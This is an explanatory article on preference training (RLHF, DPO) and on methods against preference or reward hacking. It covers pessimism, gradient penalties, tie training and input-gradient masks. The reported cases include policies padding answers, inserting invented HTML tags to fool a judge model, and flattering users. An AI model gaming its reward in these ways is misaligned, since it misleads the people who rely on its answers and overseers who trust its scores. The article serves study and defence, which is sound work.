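# Constraining which evidence a model relies on, as a guard against preference hacking

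## Preference training, proxies and what it means to rely on a feature

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers adjust its behaviour using judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers use these judgments because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT popularised.

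In any collection of preference judgments, quality correlates with other traits, such as the length of a response or the confidence of its tone, and a model can learn to produce or score those traits instead. A proxy feature is a trait that accompanies quality in the training data but isn't what makes a response good. The evidence is whatever a correct judgment should depend on, such as the question, an image or a supplied document. Some remedies add a term to the training loss that penalises dependence on proxy features or rewards dependence on the evidence. What such a term can achieve depends on how preference training works and on what "dependence" means, which is not obvious.

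### From comparisons to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the classic procedure into three steps. Developers first teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a score that stands in for human preference. Finally, they train the policy, the model that produces the responses, to score well.

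Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer one response (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss before training. The chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, so it may still be incorrect. The data also doesn't include the labeller's reason for choosing it, so it is the same whether they picked an answer because it used the document properly or because it looked thorough.

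To turn wins and losses into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that one response beats another depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a coin toss, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The reward model $r_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over the dataset $D$:

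$$L_{\mathrm{BT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

In words, the loss falls as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both cancels out. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Using the question therefore helps a reward model lower the loss only where the question changes which response wins. If the longer response won every comparison in the dataset, a reward model that ignored the question could drive the loss as low as one that used it.

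The policy $\pi$ comes next. Its usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

which means: earn a high score, but pay for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The payment is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and $\beta$ sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. As of 2026 it is still the most popular regulariser in RLHF, according to Lambert.

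Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The derivation is short. The policy that maximises the objective above has the closed form $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry gap, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

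$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. It uses the same comparisons as before, which don't record why one response was chosen over the other.

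### Preference hacking, and a guard based on pessimism

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, use "preference hacking" and "reward hacking" for the same phenomenon. A reward model, or a model that compares two responses directly, makes large errors on responses unlike those in its training data. Optimisation shifts the policy's output towards responses that score highly because of these errors. Preference hacking is scoring well on a learned model of preferences by exploiting its errors, without producing responses that people would prefer.

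*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of some base policy. It counts optimising that proxy as hacking only when the true reward ends up lower than the base policy's. Response length fits this pattern well. A starting model's longer responses may contain more information, but this stops being true once training has taught the policy to pad.

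The guard that Gupta and colleagues propose is pessimism, which Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, state as a rule of conduct: "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be." For a reward model this becomes a contest,

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

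where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all reward functions consistent with the comparisons. A response of a familiar kind gets about the same score from every member of the set. A strange one might get a high score from some and a low score from others, and the policy has to live with the low one. Gupta and colleagues approximate this by training against an opponent: while the policy improves, the algorithm adjusts the preference model to the policy's disadvantage, within limits that keep it close to its original fit on the data.

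In tests on summarising Reddit posts, two such algorithms, P3O and PRPO, produced summaries whose length settled at the average for the human-preferred summaries in the data. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, produced much longer summaries, yet its policy had a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. A policy can evidently hack length while staying close to the starting model, or move further away without doing so, which means the KL penalty alone is not sufficient protection.

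*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single misleading sample of a poor response can defeat many preference-optimisation methods, even when the data cover the good responses well, and that staying close to the starting model does not prevent this. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on a pessimistic reward without a KL penalty performed well despite ending far from the starting model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its proofs cover only a deliberately simplified setting with linear and two-layer networks.

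Pessimism limits trust in responses that the data cover poorly, whereas a constraint on reliance limits which features count, however well the data cover the response. The difference matters most when the judgments are at fault. If labellers consistently favoured longer answers, every reward function that fits their choices gives credit for length, including the most pessimistic one. A penalty on length would still counteract this, but somebody has to name the feature in advance, which pessimism does not require.

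Gupta and colleagues had a version of this problem in evaluation. On a second task, training a helpful assistant, a rival method without pessimism won 67% of its comparisons with P3O, as judged by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The rival's responses were much longer, and more than half of them were lists. When the researchers told the judge to value concision as well as helpfulness, P3O won most of the comparisons. Neither result shows which responses people would have preferred.

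Reliance constraints address a kind of failure that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call "feature-level exploitation" in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. In this failure, which they regard as the most common form of reward hacking, the policy amplifies surface traits that correlate with high scores but have no causal connection to success at the task.

### Three things "reliance" can mean

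Reliance is the degree to which a model's output would change if a given feature changed and the rest stayed the same. In practice, researchers measure three different quantities as reliance.

Relying on a feature can mean three things. The first is sensitivity to a tiny change in the feature from its current value, measured by the input gradient, which is the derivative of the output with respect to the input. The second is a share of credit for one output. An explanation method gives each input feature an attribution score, a number for how much that feature contributed to the output. The third is the effect of an intervention, in which someone changes the feature by a meaningful amount, runs the model again and compares the outputs.

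A thermostat shows how they differ. Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with one that turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. Suppose the thermostat also has a timer, so that the heater runs only if the room is below 70°F *and* the clock shows daytime. At noon, the room is at 60°F and the heater is on. How much does the heater rely on the thermometer?

- Move the reading by a hundredth of a degree and nothing happens. Sensitivity is 0.
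- Warm the sensor to 75°F, leave the clock alone, and the heater goes off. Under intervention, reliance is 1, the most it can be.
- An attribution method has to divide the credit for "on" between two conditions, both of them necessary. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing credit, averages what each input adds over every order in which one could introduce them. Starting from a warm room at night, it gives the thermometer ½ and the clock ½.

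The same device at the same moment can therefore get attributions of 0, ½ and 1 without anyone making a mistake. The attribution also depends on the starting point. If the starting point is a warm room at noon, the thermometer gets all the credit, because the clock no longer differs from its starting value.

For preference hacking, the relevant sense of reliance is the interventional one, whether changing a feature changes the score, because of how policies learn. Text is discrete, so standard reinforcement learning does not follow the reward model's gradient through the words of a response. It samples whole responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If adding three paragraphs of padding raises an answer's score, training can reinforce the padding regardless of the derivative at the original answer. Constraining gradients or attribution scores is therefore useful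 only to the extent that they track how the score responds to changes of that size.

Gradients are still popular because they take only one backward pass to compute and can go directly into a loss function. An intervention requires someone to build an altered input, and it is hard to change only the feature being tested. For example, lengthening a response usually also adds information or repetition, or changes the tone. Deleting a document from a prompt removes the evidence, but the new prompt may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

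### The reward model or the policy

A constraint can act in two places. Applied to the reward model, it joins the Bradley-Terry loss,

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{BT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(r_\theta)$$

where $\Omega$ measures reliance on an unwanted feature and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it weighs. This changes what earns a high score, and the policy feels the change only later. There is a trap in the timing. Developers check a reward model's reliance on a fixed set of prompts and responses, its audit distribution, whereas the policy, once optimised, produces responses of its own, the policy-induced distribution. A reward model can look clean on the former and give credit for the unwanted feature on the latter.

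Applying the constraint to the policy affects how it produces responses. For instance, a developer might reward the policy when its answer changes after someone removes the image it was supposed to describe. This directly targets whether the policy uses its evidence, but it doesn't correct any errors in the reward model, and a policy that uses a document closely can still flatter the reader. Constraining the reward model isn't sufficient either, because a reward model that gives no weight to length can still train a policy that ignores the document it was given. DPO mostly removes the choice between the two, since the policy's own log-probabilities serve as the reward and there is only one network to constrain.

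### Gradients with respect to inputs and to parameters

"Gradient regularisation" can refer to either of two penalties. An input-gradient penalty limits how fast the model's output changes as the input changes, with the weights held fixed, so a developer can apply it to particular parts of the input. A parameter-gradient penalty limits how fast the training objective changes as the weights change, and doesn't target any particular feature.

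Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the parameter kind. Writing $\phi$ for the policy's weights and $J(\phi)$ for its expected proxy reward, they replace the KL charge with the squared length of the gradient:

$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_{\phi} J(\phi)\big\|^2$$

The penalty steers training towards flat maxima, where a small change in the weights lowers the reward only slightly. The paper proves that at a flat maximum the proxy reward cannot change too steeply as the response changes, at least near the policy's average response. This should help if the true reward varies gradually between similar responses. In that case, when two near-identical responses get very different proxy scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong, and a flat maximum makes such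 pairs rare. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, but language models choose discrete words, and it is debatable which texts count as "near" each other. The case for using the penalty on language models therefore rests on experiments.

Those results are fairly strong. In one experiment, a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on grade-school mathematics problems, with a small language model judging its answers. Its true accuracy began at 37.5%. Training without regularisation lowered it to 1.9%, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 55.5% and with the gradient penalty to 67.8%. In a smaller model, Ackermann and colleagues saw the hack develop as extra brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge, and the gradient norm rose as the hack began. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference responses 59.2% of the time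 with the gradient penalty and 52.8% with a KL penalty. However, the judge in that experiment was GPT-4.1 nano, which had also supplied the preference data, so any bias it had would have counted as quality.

Ackermann and colleagues' method avoids sharp errors, but they acknowledge that a proxy can also be wrong over a broad, flat region. They did not encounter such a case, but they warn that the penalty could then encourage hacking and that a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. For example, a reward model might give nearly every confident-sounding answer the same high score. The penalty would then have no sharp peak to avoid, even though the score would still depend on tone.

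## How preference training teaches models to use the wrong evidence

Models learn to pad their answers if labellers prefer padded ones, but they can also come to rely on a proxy feature such as length when labellers give it no credit. Suppose labellers choose purely on quality, and better answers happen to be longer. Length then predicts which answer wins, so using it lowers the training loss.

### Reliance on proxies without bad labels

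In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens. They describe each response by a list of numbers $\phi$, containing causal features $\phi_c$, which determine how good the response is, and spurious features $\phi_s$, their name for proxy features. They assume clean preferences, meaning that changing only a proxy feature never changes which response people prefer. They also assume a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt, and training changes only the weights. Finally, they assume that training stays in a "local regime", where the predicted gap between two responses is small.

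Under these assumptions DPO becomes logistic regression. The loss on one comparison is $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi)$, where $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights since the start of training and $\Delta\phi$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. For small $z$, $\sigma(z)\approx\frac12+\frac z4$, which makes the average gradient

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta, \qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi],\quad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

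Training settles where this is zero, at $\Sigma\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\mu$. With one causal feature and one proxy, both scaled so that their squared differences average 1, the weight on the proxy is

$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s-\rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the average product of the two differences. The proxy can therefore gain weight through two channels. The first term is mean spurious bias: chosen responses have more of the proxy on average. The second is leakage, in which the proxy varies together with the causal feature and picks up some of its weight.

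For example, suppose chosen answers lead by 0.4 in quality and 0.3 in length, and $\rho$ is 0.5. Leaving out the common factor $2/\beta$, quality gets a weight of 0.33 and length gets 0.13. If chosen answers had no average lead in length, length would get −0.27, and the model would penalize long answers. When quality and length rise together, the two channels have opposite effects on the weight given to length.

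The paper's main theorem covers any number of features. If either channel is present, the proxy weights are "generically" nonzero, meaning they are zero only if the two terms cancel exactly. In the example, they cancel when the lead in length is 0.2.

The two terms cancel in the textbook case, where labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and judge by a weighted sum of the causal features. Logistic regression is then the correct model of their choices, and with enough data it recovers their weights, including the zeros on the proxies. (In the local regime, $\mu=\frac12\Sigma u$, where $u$ is the labellers' weights, so $\tilde\theta=u/\beta$.) *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), a forum post about the paper, therefore overgeneralizes when it says that DPO and RLHF make models care about every feature that correlates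 with true value, even with no mistaken preferences and unlimited data.

In practice, though, the cancellation can fail in several ways. Training may stop early, and the first gradient step already moves the proxy weights in proportion to $\mu_s$. In one of the paper's simulations, where labellers used only the causal features, the proxy weights overshot their predicted value, then drifted down but were still above it after 15,000 steps. The most realistic failure is probably that the model detects quality less clearly than it detects the proxy. An answer's length is easier to detect than its correctness, so the model can use length to make up for part of what it misses about quality.

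More data from the same source doesn't fix this, because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are averages over the training distribution, and extra comparisons only estimate them more precisely. Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall in deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons, and a shift error, which doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. To first order, the effect of the shift is $\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s\cdot(\mu_s^{Q}-\mu_s^{P})$, where $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ is the deployment distribution.

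Putting weight on a proxy is therefore harmless as long as the proxy's correlation with quality doesn't change. The same is true of reward models, but there the correlation tends to break during policy training, once the policy learns to pad its responses.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data without changing the loss function. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in their proxy features, with the winner chosen by coin toss.

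Suppose the model scores the longer of two tied answers higher by a margin $m$. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss is $-\frac12[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)]$, which is lowest at $m=0$. The two answers have the same causal features, so only changing the proxy weights can bring the margin to zero.

How far the weights shrink depends on the share $\alpha$ of ordinary comparisons and on how much the proxies vary in the ordinary pairs ($v_0$) and in the ties ($v_{\mathrm{tie}}$). If they vary equally in every direction, and a further stability condition holds, the proxy weights fall to at most

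$$\frac{\alpha v_0}{\alpha v_0+(1-\alpha)v_{\mathrm{tie}}}$$

of their former size. With ties five times as varied as ordinary pairs, a 10% share of ties brings the bound to 64%, and a 30% share brings it to 32%. In the example above, 30% ties would cut the weight on length from 0.13 to 0.03 and raise the weight on quality from 0.33 to 0.38, close to the 0.40 it would have if the model could not see length at all.

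Simulations with linear models matched the formula closely. The next experiment used a small neural network that received causal and proxy features scrambled together by a second, fixed network. The strongest proxy was much less noisy than the causal features (0.15 against 1.0), so the network could detect it more easily than quality. When the researchers reversed the correlation at test time, accuracy was about 25%, and increasing the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 128,000 did not improve it. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%.

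In the language model experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on pairs of invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees did not, but these proxies correlated closely with the better choice in training. With ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly on 92% of similar pairs, 74% of pairs without the correlation and 64% of pairs with it reversed. Adding ties to the training data changed these results to 92%, 83% and 87%. Ties whose proxies differed little raised accuracy on the reversed pairs only to 77%, so the gain did not come just from more data. The model trained with ties probably still relied somewhat on the proxies, since a model that ignored them should do about equally well on all three tests.

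These experiments all use synthetic data, and the paper names natural preference data as the next step. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. A tie can even increase reliance on proxies overall, because training readjusts the other weights in response. Choosing ties on which the model has a strong preference reduced this reliance by a similar amount with fewer ties. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead labels every tie against the favoured style, so that the average difference in style cancels. This removes the mean bias at the start of training but leaves the leakage.

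In the discussion of the forum post, one reader thought that removing a correlation by changing the dataset was close to cheating. The reader asked whether the method could handle the correlation that matters most, between looking good to a fallible judge and being good. The authors replied that it could, given pairs that are equally good but don't look equally good, but that tie training doesn't solve the separate problem of finding such pairs.

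A follow-up comment raised a harder case, in which the labels reflect a hasty judgment and the best available check is a more careful but still imperfect one. The authors agreed that ties could then reduce the model's reliance on whatever fools only the hasty judge, but could not make the model's judgment better than the careful judge's. That seems right, and it limits the method considerably. If careful judges also favour confident answers, the pairs they call ties will tend to match a confident answer with a slightly better plain one, so training on those pairs won't remove the credit the model gives to confidence.

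The post also considers two alternatives to training on ties. The first is to work out which response in a near-tie is slightly better and train on that, but the post argues that close calls are where proxies are most likely to sway a judge. The second is to build pairs in which the better response has less of the proxy. Such pairs reduce the proxy's weight faster, but someone has to name the proxy first, and too many pairs can push its weight below zero, so that the model penalizes the feature. Training on ties avoids this because it stops reducing the weight at zero.

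### Where preference models and people disagree

Real preference data contains such imbalances. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response was formatted as a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

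To find out what reward models learn from such data, the researchers tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). Ordinary responses often differ in several of these at once, so the researchers built counterfactual pairs. A language model rewrote a response to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers used the majority vote.

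Across all five features, four reward models trained on Skywork disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of these pairs, while random choices would disagree on 50%. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the jargon version 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They preferred the list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly agreed with them on that feature. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people were split about evenly.

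Jargon fits the theory particularly well. Labellers slightly favoured it in the training data, but people clearly disliked it when it was isolated. This would be expected if jargon accompanies better answers without improving them, although different people judged the two sets.

The isolation is imperfect because making an answer longer or vaguer can also change its content. In the paper's example of a lengthened answer about exercise, the longer version also mentions jogging, thirty minutes a day and cortisol. A vaguer answer contains less information by construction, so preferring it is arguably simply a misjudgment of quality.

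Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model with new training pairs. They took comparisons in which neither response had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, and trained the model to prefer the original chosen response over this new version. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

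Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. Only these changes were larger than the statistical uncertainty. Disagreement rose by about 4 to 5 points for structure and sycophancy, which could be noise. The researchers attribute the rise to overcorrection, because the models had not originally favoured these features more than people did. In the new pairs, the response with the feature always loses, which risks overcorrecting in a way that ties avoid. The experiment tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained on the corrected scores would hack less.

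### Scoring answers without the question

Besides relying on proxies, a model may also fail to use the relevant evidence, the most basic piece of which is the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this on mathematics problems, with reward models trained to estimate whether a solution is correct. They deleted the question, swapped it for another problem's question, or replaced its numbers with random ones, and measured how much the score changed. In other tests they cut parts of the solution.

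Deleting the question generally changed the scores and the ranking of solutions least. Leaving only the final answer changed the scores most. Among the changes to the question, replacing its numbers had the largest effect, especially on grade-school problems, and swapping it had a moderate effect.

The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of several solutions. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions across four benchmarks, for a strong solver paired with a small Skywork reward model and a weak solver paired with a larger Llama one.

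| What the reward model saw | Qwen 7B, best of 16 | Llama 1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Solution and its question | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution alone | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution and another question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

For the strong solver, selection by the reward model added only 2.1 points, and deleting the question reduced that gain by 0.4. For the weak solver, selection added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it. The reward model therefore produced most of the gain without the question, though the loss was not negligible.

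Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on internal consistency and not really on whether they answer the question. The deletion results fit this, but they also have another explanation. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem and says what it is solving for, so a reward model may be able to recover most of the question from the solution. All the candidates also answer the same question, so the question can change their ranking only if some of them are based on a misreading of it.

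The other two interventions suggest that the models do use the question when it is present. When the question was replaced with one from another problem, the Llama reward model's choices were no better than making no selection. When the numbers in a problem change, the old solution is normally wrong, so a model that used the question properly should lower its score. The paper reports the size of the score changes but not their direction, so it's unclear whether the scores fell.

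Deleting the question had little effect but contradicting it had a large one, so a test that only deletes evidence can understate how much a model uses it. A more informative test would pair two sound solutions, one of them to a slightly different problem, and check whether the reward model needs the question to tell them apart. The results are also limited to mathematics, where solutions restate far more of the question than advice or a summary would.

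### Proxies with a location and proxies without one

Developers must specify what a constraint on reliance applies to, and this is much easier for some proxies than for others. A hotel's street number occupies a few known tokens in the prompt. A developer can mark those tokens with a mask, penalise the model's sensitivity to them, or change the number and see whether the model's choice changes. The same is true of a stock phrase such as "You're absolutely right" at the start of an answer. Developers can often locate the evidence too, because the question, the image and the supplied document are separable parts of the input.

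Every word in a response contributes to its length, so masking the length would mean masking the whole response, including its content. Input gradients don't help much either, because they hold the number of tokens fixed. Vagueness is also hard to locate, because each sentence in a vague answer may be acceptable on its own, and the problem is what the answer as a whole leaves out.

Jargon and sycophancy fall in between. Technical terms are easy to find, but some are the right words for the answer. Sycophancy depends on a match between the user's stated opinion and the response. The opinion is easy to locate in the prompt, but hiding it from the model might also obscure what the user is asking.

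Masks, and penalties that work through them, are therefore best suited to proxies that occupy known tokens and carry no information the model needs. For properties of the whole response, a developer can compare complete responses that differ in the property, as with ties and counterfactual pairs, or measure the property directly and correct the score for it. Length is easy to measure because a program can count it, but vagueness is much harder because developers usually measure it with another language model, which has its own biases.

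## Penalties on the input gradient

When a proxy feature occupies known pixels or words, a developer can mark them and penalise the model for being sensitive to them. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed the version of this idea that later methods build on, though they were working on classifiers rather than preference training. One of their motivating cases was a model that predicted risk in pneumonia patients and learned that asthma lowered it, because asthmatic patients in the training data had received better care. Any doctor could have spotted the mistake, and Ross and colleagues wanted a way to put such knowledge into the loss.

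### The loss

For each training example $n$, the developer supplies a mask $m_n$, with a 1 for every input feature that should be irrelevant and a 0 for the rest. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta)=\underbrace{-\sum_n \log p_{n,y_n}}_{\text{task loss}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{gradient penalty}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

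where $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, and $y_n$ is the correct class.

The task loss falls as the model gives more probability to the correct answers. The gradient penalty squares the rate at which the summed log-probabilities change with each input feature in the mask. It is zero when tiny changes to those features have no effect on the sum. Weight decay keeps all the weights small and doesn't target any particular feature.

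Ross and colleagues could also have rewarded large gradients on the relevant features. They decided against it because small changes to an input far from the decision boundary should barely change a good model's output, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

They penalise log-probabilities because this worked best in practice, and the algebra suggests why. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is only 0.01 once the model is 99% sure, whatever made it sure. The corresponding factor for the summed log-probabilities is $1-2p$, which is still 0.98 in size at that point. (It does vanish at even odds.)

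Developers normally choose a penalty strength such as $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out data, but here the held-out data contains the same misleading feature, so a model that uses it will score well. Preference data poses the same difficulty, since held-out comparisons from the same labellers favour the same proxies. Instead of relying on held-out accuracy, Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the task loss and the gradient penalty are about equally large. In their test, a tenfold error made little difference, but a far larger $\lambda_1$ outweighed the task loss and reduced the model to guessing.

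### An example with two weights

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is a core feature and $x_2$ is a decoy. In training, both always equal the target, which is either 1 or −1. The squared error is then $(1-w_1-w_2)^2$, and the input gradient for the decoy is simply $w_2$. With a penalty of strength $L$, the loss is

$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2+0.1\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)+L\,w_2^2$$

The squared error alone doesn't determine which feature the model uses, because any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Weight decay splits the weight evenly, since two medium weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. With $L=0$, both weights are 0.476. If the decoy later has the opposite sign from the core feature, say $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, the two cancel and the prediction is 0.

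Setting the derivatives to zero gives $0.1\,w_1=(0.1+L)\,w_2$. With $L=10$, the core weight is 101 times the decoy weight, at about 0.901 and 0.009 respectively. The prediction for the conflicting input is now about 0.89. The model fits the training data slightly worse, as its predictions fall from 0.95 to 0.91.

The penalty acts only on the decoy weight $w_2$, so the core weight $w_1$ rises indirectly. With $L=10$ and a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient step from the even split lowers the decoy weight from 0.476 to 0.381 and leaves the core weight unchanged. The predictions are now too small, so the squared error pushes the core weight up on the next step. This works because $x_1$ alone is enough to predict the target. If the decoy carried information that no other feature had, the penalty would lower training accuracy and the model could not use other features to make up the loss.

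### What a training step involves

In a real network, the input gradient isn't a single weight, and the training algorithm has to compute it afresh for every example:

1. Run the model forwards on a batch and compute the task loss.
2. Run backwards from the output to the input, to get the derivative with respect to each input feature.
3. Apply the mask, square and add up what is left, and add the result to the loss.
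4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, and update them.

Ordinary training also runs backwards once, to compute how the loss changes with the weights. Here the loss itself contains a derivative, so step 4 has to differentiate through step 2 to compute how a change in each weight would change the model's sensitivity to its input.

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes this as training a network of twice the depth, formed by joining the forward and backward passes. Etmann counts the large linear operations, such as matrix multiplications, which take most of the time. Without a penalty, a network with $\ell$ layers needs $2\ell-1$ of them per step. If the penalised gradient is that of the training loss, some results can be reused and the count is $4\ell-1$. For other gradients, including the one that Ross and colleagues penalise, it is generally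 $5\ell-2$. For 24 layers, the counts are 47, 95 and 118, so a penalty makes each step take roughly two to two and a half times as long.

Etmann also looked at networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The input gradient of such a network is constant within small regions and jumps at their borders, so the penalty can jump too. He found that averaging over a batch of examples largely smooths out these jumps.

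### The 2017 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on small networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, using data in which they knew exactly what was misleading.

The best-known test, Decoy MNIST, uses a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers added a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so it revealed the correct answer, but in the test images the shade was random. On the original digits, the network scored 98% in training and 96% on the test. With the decoys, it scored 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test. When the researchers masked the squares and applied the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level of the original digits.

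A 55% score is still far better than the 10% expected from guessing, so the unpenalised network had learned something about the digits as well as the squares. It relied on a mixture of the two, like the even split in the two-weight example.

In a second test, the researchers joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Accuracy averaged 92% over 350 random splits of the data, but fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. After they penalised the flower features in training, removing those measurements made almost no difference.

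A third test shows how many masks the method needs. The researchers made tiny colour images in two classes, which a network could separate by checking either whether the four corners matched or whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Without masks, networks always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners in about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, made them switch to the other rule. When every training batch included masked examples, 50 were enough. With intermediate amounts of masking or penalty strengths, the networks combined the two rules, so a partial drop in sensitivity to a proxy doesn't mean that the model has switched to the evidence.

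Masks could also reduce the amount of training data needed. When everything except the corners was masked, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masking the corners instead lowered accuracy on small datasets, probably because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

These results are clean, but the conditions were ideal. The researchers had inserted the misleading features themselves, so the masks were exactly right, and another feature always predicted the label nearly as well.

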